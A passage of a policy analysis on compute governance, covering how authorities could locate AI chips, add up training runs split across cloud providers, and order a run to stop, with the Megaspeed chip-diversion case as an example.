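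A data-center owner can match a customer's machines to a building through its lease and equipment inventory. The power meter provides a separate check. The Amazon cluster described earlier would draw about 1.25 kilowatts per H100 before cooling. At that rate:

- 10,000 chips draw 12.5 megawatts
- 758 chips, just over the US capacity threshold, draw 0.95 megawatts

If an operator says it is running 10,000 H100s in a building that draws three megawatts, most of them are idle or elsewhere. But 758 chips would use less than 1% of the power in a 100-megawatt data center, and normal variation could easily hide their use. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

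An authority can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by its power use. Ansari found no published estimate of how often a search based on power would mistake one for the other. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, which helps when the authority has no customer or address to start from. These images stay useful for months because buildings don't move, but they don't show which tenant is using which machines.

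Malaysia plans to collect some of this information directly. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). If both figures cover the same building, officials could compare them as in the example above. The Vanguard USA doesn't give a start date or describe how the disclosures would work.

A chip registry would go further by listing each chip's serial number, owner and location. Ansari mentions registries among the proposals for international agreements. Some existing registries contain similar information for other reasons. In an article reproduced by HeadTopics (*US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, 2026), Reuters examined a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment used to secure loans and found up to 764 AI servers and modules, worth $270 million, that companies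 linked to a former Megaspeed executive had financed. The registry listed much of the equipment at a Shanghai data center, but it didn't show whether the servers contained restricted chips, or how and when they had entered China. Serial numbers would help answer both questions, as long as owners reported every move.

### Checking that the chips are there

An inspector can compare the serial numbers in a building with the shipping records. But inspections are slow and don't cover the days between visits, so US lawmakers and Nvidia have also turned to software.

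The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a location check for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, it was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass.

The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require tracking software. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic on-site audits" instead. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator with enough notice could move chips before the auditors arrive, so inspections should be random. The objection seems right, although the Commerce Department could still choose random inspections.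 The department would have up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement.

The chip could also send a signal that someone can use to work out its location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded that this would be the cheapest method. The US semiconductor industry's trade association had called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

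On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud providers based outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software monitored more than 100,000 chips at the time, about the number in a single cluster at the revoked executive order's limit. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It didn't say when the requirement would take effect (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)) or what would happen to a provider that ignored it (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

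According to a description Nvidia published in May 2026, a small program on each machine sends readings to the company in near real time. Once a day, or on request, the chip can also sign a report with a key stored inside it. The report confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Chips from the B200's generation and the next one can sign these reports. The older H100 can only send readings, so Nvidia has weaker evidence of which H100 is sending them.

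Nvidia's description doesn't explain how the software determines where a chip is. The software groups machines by the site where the operator enrolled them, but that alone would only show where the operator claims they are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses communication delays, which are much harder to fake.

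### What a delay measurement proves

A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. For a round trip of 5 milliseconds:

- 5 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 2.5 milliseconds each way
- 300,000 kilometers a second × 0.0025 seconds = 750 kilometers
- at two-thirds of that speed, in fiber: 500 kilometers

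The chip is probably much closer, because network equipment adds delay and cables rarely follow a straight line. The 500-kilometer limit assumes that the signal traveled entirely through fiber. Radio signals travel at almost the full speed of light, so an authority that needs proof should use 750 kilometers.

If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Jakarta, about 900 kilometers away, and China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away. But the chip could be in Singapore, in Johor in Malaysia or on the Indonesian island of Batam, which are all under different governments. Placing the chip in Johor, 30 kilometers from the server, adds only 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip through fiber, and network equipment can add a longer delay than that. An authority that needs to know the country would have to use other records or visit the building.

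A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a chip in Johor might take 40 milliseconds to answer when the network is busy or the signal takes a long route. The authority could repeat the test, try a server closer to the claimed site and then send an inspector if the replies are still slow.

The reply also needs a signature that only that chip can produce. Otherwise the test locates whichever machine answered.

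Even a perfect test shows only where the chip is, not whose job it is running. A chip in Johor might be processing queries from a bank's customers in the morning and training a model for a restricted company in the afternoon, and it would pass the test both times. If the training run then moved to Japan, the chip in Johor would still pass. To locate the run, an official has to match the chip's serial number with the provider's record of who was using that machine at the time.

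### Chips rented abroad and the Megaspeed case

A Chinese company's training run might be outside China, ordinarily because the company rents chips there. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that US export controls didn't prohibit this. An October study by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access to overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to a November 2026 Associated Press article carried by WFTV. A count of the chips in China would miss that third.

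The estimate is a forecast, and it predates the November rule, which may reduce the share. But Chinese companies' reactions to the rule suggest the rentals were substantial. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said everyone in China now had less advanced computing power, and that this would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could disrupt some of its plans for data centers abroad.

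In the Megaspeed case, the suspicion is instead that chips physically went to places other than those declared. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises an official US statement. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The November 2026 statement announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

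*Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Singaporean authorities suspect servers declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere. Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether chips that did arrive have since left the country. Megaspeed's subsidiary, Speedmatrix, needed no permit to import them, although exporting such chips from Malaysia has required one since July 2025. Permit records would therefore cover lawful exports but not imports, so an official would have to rely on customs declarations to trace arrivals.

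A single unnamed official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) said that police in Indonesia, acting on an FBI request, found server racks that had apparently never been used and no AI chips. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware probably went to Indonesia and that much of it then went to China, but the article does not independently confirm this.

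The newspaper visited the subsidiary's registered address, a floor of an office building in Jakarta, but the subsidiary wasn't on the building's tenant list. Another company there confirmed that the subsidiary used its office, and said it also rented space in a data center on an industrial estate outside the city. The article places the search at the office but also mentions a police search on the industrial estate, so it is unclear where the empty racks were. Finding no chips in the rented data-center space would be much stronger evidence of a problem than finding none at an office, where chips would not be expected.

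On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The official notice cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but doesn't state that any took place (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*). One of the seven is a unit of Alibaba, which calls the unit's listing a mistake. The public evidence so far supports serious suspicion about where some of the hardware went, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China or what anyone trained on them.

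The listing also affected existing location records. By early December, the data-center company DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). When a tenant has to leave, its machines may move to another building or owner, so an authority should list their serial numbers first.

### How quickly a location goes out of date

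In the Megaspeed case, 18 months passed between the request for Nvidia's records and the official statement. That pace can be acceptable for tracing hardware, but 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

Even monthly reports may be too slow for such a run. If providers report each month's use ten days after the month ends, the information is between 10 and 40 days old when it arrives. A 29-day run that began on the first of the month would already be over. A three-month run on reserved machines that began the same day would still have about 50 days left, and would probably be in the same place.

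For a job that changes region at random, every L hours on average, the chance that it has not moved t hours after a record was made is:

chance that it has not moved = e^(−t ÷ L)

The SkyNomad job described earlier moved about every six hours. At that rate, a record of its location has an 85% chance of still being right after one hour, 37% after six hours and 2% after a day. The formula doesn't account for jobs that return to an earlier region, as the SkyNomad job did.

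| Source | Run on reserved machines for three months | Job that moves about every six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | Probably gives the right site, with weeks left to act | Gives past hours in each region, but not the current one |
| Live allocation record | Confirms the site and shows any failover | Gives the current region if the official can see it within minutes |
| Inspection | Confirms the chips and their serial numbers | Confirms the chips, but another customer may be using them by then |

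An authority could use live records without a permanent connection to every provider's systems by requiring providers to keep the logs and answer a request about a named customer within, say, 15 minutes. If the run moved every six hours, the answer would have a 96% chance of still being right when it arrived. The authority would still need the slower ownership checks to find the customer's name before making the request.

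Slow records work best for the largest runs, because these probably use reserved machines and could move to few other sites. The published examples of jobs that change country within hours used only four to eight chips. Fine-tuning jobs on a few hundred revocable chips fall in between, and an inspector who arrives a week later could easily miss them.

Live records also have a gap when a job moves to another provider. The old provider's log ends with the customer releasing the machines, just as it would if the run had finished.

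## Adding up one run from several providers' records

When a training run uses several cloud providers, none of them has a record of the whole run, so someone has to combine their records to see that the parts belong to one model. This matters most when the developer has divided the run to keep each part below a reporting threshold, a practice researchers call compute structuring.

### How banks add up split payments

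US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer who deposited $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon would avoid the report if the bank looked at each deposit separately. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, explains that a bank must treat such payments as one transaction if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, counts all of a bank's domestic branches together.

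FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, ruled that a bank doesn't have to add up the transactions of several businesses based only on the fact that they have the same main owner. The bank's obligation depends on all the circumstances. The same question would arise over whether to add up the chips rented by a drug company and a games studio that one investor owns.

Another FinCEN ruling concerned a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. Similarly, two resellers of one provider's machines could serve the same customer without knowing about each other's sales, while the provider knows about both. The rule depends on what the institution knows, so it matters whether the provider can identify its resellers' customers.

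Applied to computing, this rule would add up a customer's use across accounts and regions at one provider. It wouldn't add up the parts of a run split among three unrelated providers, just as it doesn't require two unrelated banks to combine payments of $6,000 made to each. But the bank adds up the payments whatever the customer's reason for splitting them, and that feature is worth copying. An authority with a similar rule could count a divided run without proving that the developer meant to avoid a threshold.

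### Sorting the jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to add up jobs across providers. Each provider sorts its own jobs by size and reports the large ones. Someone with every provider's reports then tests whether one customer's jobs could add up to a large training run.

The provider needs to know which chips the customer requested and for how long, how fast the network between the machines is, how much data enters and leaves, and how much energy the job uses. Some providers also record how busy the chips and their memory are. None of this requires access to the customer's code or training data. The provider then compares three figures for each job with a threshold:

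- the job's total computation
- its rate of computation per second
- the network speed between its machines

The provider labels a job "training" if all three figures reach their thresholds or if the customer declares it as training. If only one or two figures do, the label is "potentially training". The provider labels all other jobs "non-training" and excludes them. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total computation at 10^24 FLOP. A much higher threshold could exclude the parts of a divided run before anyone adds them up.

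This sorting is deliberately coarse because Seferis and Fist prefer an unnecessary inspection to a missed run. A chatbot with millions of users can need as many chips as a training run, and the provider would label it "potentially training". Seferis and Fist also argue that a customer can disguise a training job only by adding activity to it, because the training still needs the same computation, speed and bandwidth.

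Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, say that the method relies on each provider reliably recognising training on its own chips. This claim seems too strong for the first sorting, which is by size. Recognition matters more afterwards, when officials want to remove the large jobs that aren't training.

Rahman and Tajdari built software that detects training using nine readings per second from each chip, including power, temperature and memory use. It was right 98.2% of the time overall, and wrongly labeled about 3% of other jobs as training. On the hardest disguised jobs, of a type new to the software, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%. No test used more than eight data-center chips in one machine.

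Suppose a divided run counts only if three providers each recognise their part. If their errors are independent:

- ordinary training, recognised 98.9% of the time: 0.989³ ≈ 97%
- hardest disguised jobs: between 0.43³ ≈ 8% and 0.87³ ≈ 66%

The errors would probably not be independent, because a disguise that works at one provider may also work at the others. An authority shouldn't remove a large job from the total just because software has classified it as something else.

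### Joining the jobs

The next stage takes all of one customer's jobs that could be training and examines every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest. If jobs follow one another, the method adds up their computation and divides the total by the time they took together to get a rate. The customer is due for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold or the rate reaches a limit. The method adds up simultaneous jobs only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It then applies both tests to combinations of successive and simultaneous jobs.

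Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit so low that a customer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, at the H100 speed assumed earlier:

- 10^26 ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations a second
- 1.06 × 10^18 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 2,640 H100s

For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the limit would be 264 H100s. The developer in the earlier example, who rented 600 H100s from each of three providers in turn, would exceed it at the first provider. The rate limit therefore detects successive jobs well, even if the providers don't share their records. The drawback is that it also catches many other customers, since 264 chips is a modest cluster.

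Simultaneous jobs are harder to detect because each can stay below the rate limit while together they exceed it. Someone has to combine the providers' records and decide whether the jobs are connected. Heim and colleagues say providers already measure the data entering and leaving their clusters, and sometimes charge for it. Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold a few orders of magnitude below the size of a frontier model multiplied by the number of updates in a run.

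The exact setting matters a great deal with low-communication training. For Covenant-72B, the volunteer-network model, the calculation is roughly:

- 144 gigabytes of weights × 165,000 steps ≈ 24,000 terabytes
- a thousandth of that: 24 terabytes
- a ten-thousandth: 2.4 terabytes

Each place in the network uploaded about 11 terabytes over the 81 days, assuming it sent one compressed 2-gigabyte update per round. That is below the first of these thresholds and above the second. Counting downloads as well would make the connection easier to see. But 2.4 terabytes over 81 days is only about 30 gigabytes a day, and an ordinary business could exceed that by backing up its files.

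Seferis and Fist identify one case in which their method fails: training whose parts hardly need to exchange data. They doubted that low-communication training would work at the frontier, partly because the published tests had used models of at most a billion parameters. Tests have since reached 72 billion parameters, though still with far less computation than frontier training uses. Seferis and Fist also expected the exchanges to form a regular pattern that providers could recognise, but Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise such patterns.

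Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible. They check the method against the scenarios they describe, but report no field trial or test on a provider's records.

### The method's assumptions and the market of 2026

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training. Heim and colleagues listed nine of the largest operators in 2024, including some, such as Meta, that mainly use their own machines. The assumption may still hold for the very largest runs, but a run can cross a legal threshold with much less. Over 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend on a run:

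- 69.4 million chip-hours ÷ 13,140 hours ≈ 5,300 H100s for 10^26 FLOP
- 6.94 million chip-hours ÷ 13,140 hours ≈ 530 H100s for 10^25 FLOP

Many more than ten companies can presumably supply 530 chips, and a provider that supplies only part of a run needs even fewer. Megaspeed isn't among the nine, but it bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, which is about 92,000 chips if each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000. Seferis and Fist say that the precise number of providers doesn't matter. That is true for adding up the records, but the number does matter for getting complete records, because the total is wrong if even one provider of a large part of the run doesn't report.

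Heim and colleagues argued that a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share of a run below a threshold. They assumed that the threshold is just above the largest existing models and that the next generation needs about ten times as much computation. The argument holds for a run of 10^27 FLOP and a threshold of 10^26, but a developer could divide a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP between two providers and stay below the same threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also well below the largest existing models. Training Llama 3 had already used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

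The method also needs providers to verify who their customers are, because it groups jobs by customer. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify identities. But in the US, the general duty that BIS proposed in January 2024 never became final, and the checks under the November 2026 rule are meant to find customers tied to restricted countries. Providers hold names, card details and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. Two subsidiaries of one developer will also look like separate customers unless both providers record the same parent company.

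The weakest assumption is that reports are shared. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that sharing was only partially in place, and they consider the main difficulty political. The EU and California require developers to report on their models, and the US requires some chip suppliers to report shipments. None of these rules requires providers to combine their records of customers' jobs.

Seferis and Fist are on firmer ground in assuming that developers are impatient. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth doing. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started too early:

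longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth in chip performance per dollar + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

Rahman's figures are 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold growth a year. As continuous rates, these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman expects much slower growth under a strict international agreement, which would raise the result to about two years, still less than the three years on which the rate limit is based. The formula applies to developers competing at the frontier, and a developer willing to accept an older level of capability could take longer.

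### Three providers and one owner

Suppose three providers record the following amounts for customers with the same owner, and all of it went into one model:

- 4.0 × 10^25 + 3.5 × 10^25 + 3.0 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

No provider has recorded half of California's threshold of 10^26, but the total exceeds it. If 5% of the work was a repeat of steps lost in interruptions, the result changes:

- 1.05 × 10^26 × 95% = 9.975 × 10^25 FLOP

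The model is now just below the threshold. A law that relies on adding up records therefore has to specify whether repeated work counts. The argument for excluding it is that it adds nothing to the model, and that counting it would make a developer on revocable capacity reach the threshold sooner than one on reserved machines. But providers can measure only the total including repeats, and the authority would need the developer's own logs to subtract them. Counting everything is simpler and leaves less to dispute. An official can still estimate the total without repeats from the finished model, which would be about 9.96 × 10^25 FLOP for a trillion parameters and 16.6 trillion tokens, for example.

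The law also needs to define how providers convert chip-hours into FLOP. If each provider makes its own assumption about utilisation, the resulting differences could easily exceed the 5%. If all three estimates were wrong in the same direction by up to the 30% that the EU's guidelines allow, the true total could be anywhere from about 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.37 × 10^26. An authority might therefore start asking questions at a recorded total of 7 × 10^25, while keeping the threshold for the legal duty at 10^26.

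The law also needs to define "one owner". It could mean the ultimate parent, anyone with a 25% stake or whoever controls the project, and these can be different parties. Two unrelated companies might also pay for one model together, and a total for each owner would miss it. Since the legal threshold applies to the model, ownership should only help find jobs that may belong together.

Finally, the law has to set the period over which compute is added up. Banks add up payments over one business day, whereas Seferis and Fist's method goes back to the customer's first job. A customer that keeps 200 H100s busy with small, unrelated models would reach 10^25 FLOP after about four years without exceeding the rate limit. A three-year period would exclude this customer and still match the period used to set that limit.

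In the EU and California, the developer already has to count the whole run, so combining the providers' records would mainly help an authority notice that a report is missing or that its figure is too low.

### Totals that do not belong to one run

The same three records could have quite different explanations.

| What the three records cover | Computation used to train the largest model |
|---|---|
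| One run, counting repeated work | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| One run, without the 5% repeated | 9.975 × 10^25 |
| One run at the first two providers, with idle standby machines at the third | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| One run at the first and third providers, with an unrelated project at the second | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Training at the first provider, with the finished model serving users from the other two | 4.0 × 10^25 |

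A provider that calculates computation from a customer's reserved hours will include standby machines in the total. Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate, as opposed to an empirical one based on measurements such as chip activity, data traffic and power. Idle chips use much less power than busy ones, so the provider can usually correct the error by checking power measurements. It should also keep the reserved figure, because the customer could start using the standby machines at any time.

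Counting unrelated projects as one run is a bigger problem, because Seferis and Fist's method adds up successive jobs without testing whether anything passed between them. If the jobs belong to one run, its checkpoint has to move from one provider to the next. The checkpoint is about 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. An official could check whether roughly this much data left the old provider near the end of its job and reached the new one around the start of the next. The data might have stopped at a storage company on the way, so its absence from one log wouldn't prove that the jobs were unrelated.

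Many companies also use several clouds for ordinary reasons, such as training a model at one and serving users from another. Copying the finished weights of a trillion-parameter model between providers means transferring about 2 terabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter. That data travels in one direction, whereas the sites of a joint run keep sending each other updates for weeks.

Seferis and Fist think false alarms are tolerable because few companies can train frontier models. But Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high when the provider reports its customer to a regulator. Their concern matters more at the EU's threshold, where the rate limit would catch any customer with more than 264 H100s. After an alarm, the authority could reasonably start by asking the customer to explain its jobs, then inspect only if the explanation doesn't fit the records.

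### Whether divided runs can be detected

Seferis and Fist consider detection "probably both feasible and practical", but they assume that providers share information. Kryś and colleagues find that sharing missing and call detection challenging without it. They refer readers to Seferis and Fist for concrete proposals. The two groups disagree mainly about timing. Seferis and Fist believe that providers could put most of the method in place very quickly, but Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was too slow to keep up with the risk.

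Rahman concludes from a simulation that registering only clusters above a certain size would miss some large runs. The simulation extrapolates well beyond published experiments, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty in the figures above 10^26 FLOP. It also concerns developers that own their machines, so there may be no provider with records to add up. The result is a good reason not to rely on cluster thresholds alone, but it provides little evidence on whether commercial providers could share records to detect a run that a customer had split among them.

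Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, observes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers. This makes detection easier, because an authority could cover most of that computing power with a small number of reporting duties. Barnett adds that as the total number of chips grows, even a small share outside these data centers could be enough for a large run.

### Finding runs without complete provider records

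A chip registry would help when a provider doesn't report or there is no provider. Rahman expects it to work especially well against widely spread runs, since these are less efficient and need more chips for the same result. But the registry would have gaps, because many chips were sold before anyone kept such a list. It also wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an approach in which data-center operators would keep a register of their jobs and show that a large enough share of their chip-hours did not go into a large training run. Officials could check an entry by having part of the job rerun in a data center that all sides trust. The unexplained hours also have to be added up across operators. If three operators each leave 3 million H100-hours unexplained, none alone has enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP,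 which takes 6.9 million, but together they have 9 million.

Rahman also proposes registering clusters based on their memory, which determines how large a model a site can hold. Past and proposed rules have counted only computing speed. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, for example, would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman would add any cluster with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s have, which is 1,280 gigabytes. This would make avoiding registration more expensive, but not impossible.

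Rahman expects the memory limit to place little burden on ordinary users, because an older eight-chip server has only 640 gigabytes. But a standard machine with eight B200s has 1,536 gigabytes, or 192 per chip. That machine also has the computing power of about 18 H100s, so it would need registration even without the memory limit. With these limits, an authority would be registering single machines, and its register would be far longer than a register of data centers.

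Whistleblowers can reveal that records held by several providers belong to the same run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed a bill to create a similar program for illegal chip exports, and another could cover unauthorised training. Rahman argues that a run at hundreds of sites needs many staff, any of whom could report it. This argument is weaker for a run at three commercial providers, where a small team with an orchestrator may be enough. But someone on that team probably knows the run's total size, which none of the providers know.

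Short-notice inspections could then test suspicions raised by a tip or a combined total. Rahman cites the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's sites, at 18 a year between 2011 and 2022. Inspecting one site may produce evidence that leads to the others, but it would also alert the developer. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across all suspected sites. Purchase and payment records can help identify those sites beforehand.

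Rahman sees little value in monitoring internet traffic in general, because most of it is encrypted and its volume alone reveals too little. Barnett mentions enlisting internet companies but warns that competent adversaries might get around them. Traffic records seem more useful once an authority has identified a particular customer and a few sites to compare.

### Why providers may not share

A customer's total computing use is commercially sensitive because a rival could use it to estimate how large the customer's next model will be and when it will be ready. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to state clearly in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it. They also suggest that providers report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect most customers, but when a run is divided among providers, each may see nothing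 suspicious, so providers would have to share at least each customer's total before they suspect a violation.

Competition law is another obstacle. If competing providers exchange lists of large customers and how much each one rents, they could use the information to set prices or divide the market. Heim and colleagues mention this risk only briefly. Sending the figures to a public authority would avoid much of this risk, as long as the authority doesn't pass one provider's figures to another.

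A run is hardest to add up when its records are in different countries. The authority may need to know who owns each customer to match the accounts, and privacy law protects personal information, such as the owners' names and birth dates, more than a company's chip-hours. The EU's top court has struck down two agreements for sending personal data to the US, and Heim and colleagues expect similar resistance to US rules that require reporting on foreign customers. Governments may also distrust one another's motives. Heim and colleagues point to a Chinese law that requires companies to assist with intelligence work, and to a US surveillance order in 2022 that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

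They suggest that a US provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would exchange some information with the US. For the longer term, they propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries share a strong interest in stopping organised crime, but some might see lighter oversight of AI as a way to attract investment. A provider in such a country might never report its part of the run. In the three-provider example, losing any one record would bring the total below 10^26.

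### Calculating a total without revealing its parts

Providers could give an authority the total without showing anyone their individual figures. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), which is about markets for data, describes how several computers can add up numbers that none of them sees. Each provider splits its figure into random pieces and sends one piece to each of three computers under separate control. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the earlier example might look like this:

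| Provider's figure | Piece for computer A | Piece for computer B | Piece for computer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | −2.3 |
| 3.5 | −0.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the pieces | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The three computers publish only their sums, which add up to 10.5 (6.4 + 2.5 + 1.6), or 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. A real system would draw the pieces from a much larger range so that a single piece reveals nothing about the figure it came from. The providers shouldn't receive the total, because if only two of them serve a customer, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The system could also report only whether the total exceeds the threshold.

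The system must match a run's records across providers before adding them up. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers instead of legal names, but every provider must then use the same identifier for the same owner. Even without names, people in the industry could probably guess who some of the largest customers are, because so few rent tens of thousands of chips.

Adding three numbers this way takes very little computation. Comparing every customer's jobs, times and data transfers would take much more, and *DICOMPUTE* (2026) notes that such cryptographic methods have significant overhead. The alternative is to process the records in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't inspect. This is usually faster, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker and guard against information leaking through side effects such as timing.

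Neither method can detect a provider that enters a false figure, so the authority would still need to compare some entries with invoices and power use. A total above the threshold doesn't prove that the jobs trained one model, but it would give the authority a specific reason to request that owner's job logs. Providers wouldn't have to hand over detailed records about everyone else.

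## Ordering a run to stop

Disconnecting a training run's machines may not stop the run, because its orchestrator looks for replacements as it would after a hardware fault. To pause the run, an authority has to choose who receives the order, prevent a restart, decide whether to let the run save one last checkpoint, block access to the checkpoints, check that the chips have stopped and set terms for resuming.

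### Whom to order

| Recipient | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The whole run, at every site | The authority depends on the company that loses most by obeying |
| Provider | Every machine it rents to the customer | It can't reach other providers' machines and may have to close the whole account |
| Data-center owner | The power to a building, or to one tenant's part of it | It may cut off unrelated tenants and customers |

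The developer can stop one job and leave its other services running, and it knows about sites that the authority may have missed. But an order also warns an unwilling developer.

Cloud providers can stop a run without the developer's agreement, and their logs show whether they did. Each provider needs a separate order, possibly from a different government. If a provider sold the capacity through a reseller, the order has to identify the end customer's machines, or the provider will cut off all the reseller's customers.

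A data-center owner often doesn't know which racks are carrying the run, but its building can't leave the country, so the owner can still cut the power if a foreign provider ignores the authority. If the developer seems likely to cooperate, there is a good case for sending orders to the developer and its known providers at the same time, so that the developer stops the run cleanly and the providers confirm that it has stopped.

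A volunteer network may have nobody in charge to receive an order. Kryś and colleagues describe a design in which the machines coordinate among themselves, accept newcomers without anyone's approval and reorganise when some drop out. Covenant-72B wasn't fully decentralised, so an order to its validator or storage company could have disrupted the joint run. Every contributor would still have kept a copy of the model.

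### Preventing the restart

Whoever carries out the order should switch off automatic failover before disconnecting any machines, because a small job can resume on a replacement within minutes.

A cooperative developer can switch off failover in the orchestrator. Otherwise, each provider has to refuse the customer's new requests. An order that lists machine numbers is too narrow, because the job may return on different machines. The order should name the customer and any companies with the same owner, and cover standby machines they have already reserved. It could still let the customer keep the machines that serve its users, as long as the provider watches for training on them.

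Revocable capacity makes it easier to take the machines away but harder to stop the run. A provider can withdraw spot machines within minutes, often without breaking its contract. Google Cloud's spot terms allow this for any reason. AWS and Microsoft list specific grounds in theirs, so they would need to rely on another part of the contract to withdraw machines for any other reason. A binding legal order would normally override the contract terms for both spot and reserved machines. The terms matter more when an official has only asked for help, or when the provider acts on its own suspicion.

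Revocable capacity is the easiest for a provider to withdraw, but withdrawing it is the least likely to end a run, because jobs on it are built to resume elsewhere. A run on 10,000 reserved chips may have nowhere else to resume.

### When the order reaches one provider of three

Consider a run spread equally over three providers, with 60 days left. An order reaches one provider, and the run continues on the other two:

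- work left: 3 providers × 60 days = 180 provider-days
- time needed on two providers: 180 ÷ 2 = 90 days
- delay: 90 − 60 = 30 days

If the order reaches two providers, the remaining one needs 180 days to finish the run, a delay of 120 days. With ten equal providers, losing one would delay the run by less than a week.

These figures assume that the developer finds no replacement machines. If it rents equivalent ones after ten days, it loses only a third of its capacity for those ten days, which delays the run by about three and a third days. An order that takes away machines but allows new requests might therefore achieve very little.

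The example also assumes that the run can continue without one site. With low-communication training, the run may pause only briefly. A conventionally synchronized run would halt until the developer reorganized it. Each remaining site would then have to process half of every batch instead of a third, unless the developer used smaller batches. Learning is also more efficient with fewer sites. By Epoch AI's naive formula, two sites need about 8% less computation than three for the same result, which would cut the 90 days to about 83.

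Orders that arrive one after another leave similar gaps. If the three providers receive theirs on days 0, 10 and 20, the run still completes 30 provider-days of work, 20 in the first interval and 10 in the second. That is a sixth of the work remaining in the example, but it would be enough to finish a run with only ten days left on all three providers. A partial stop is still useful if the authority uses the extra 30 days to reach the other providers.

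### A last save or an immediate cut

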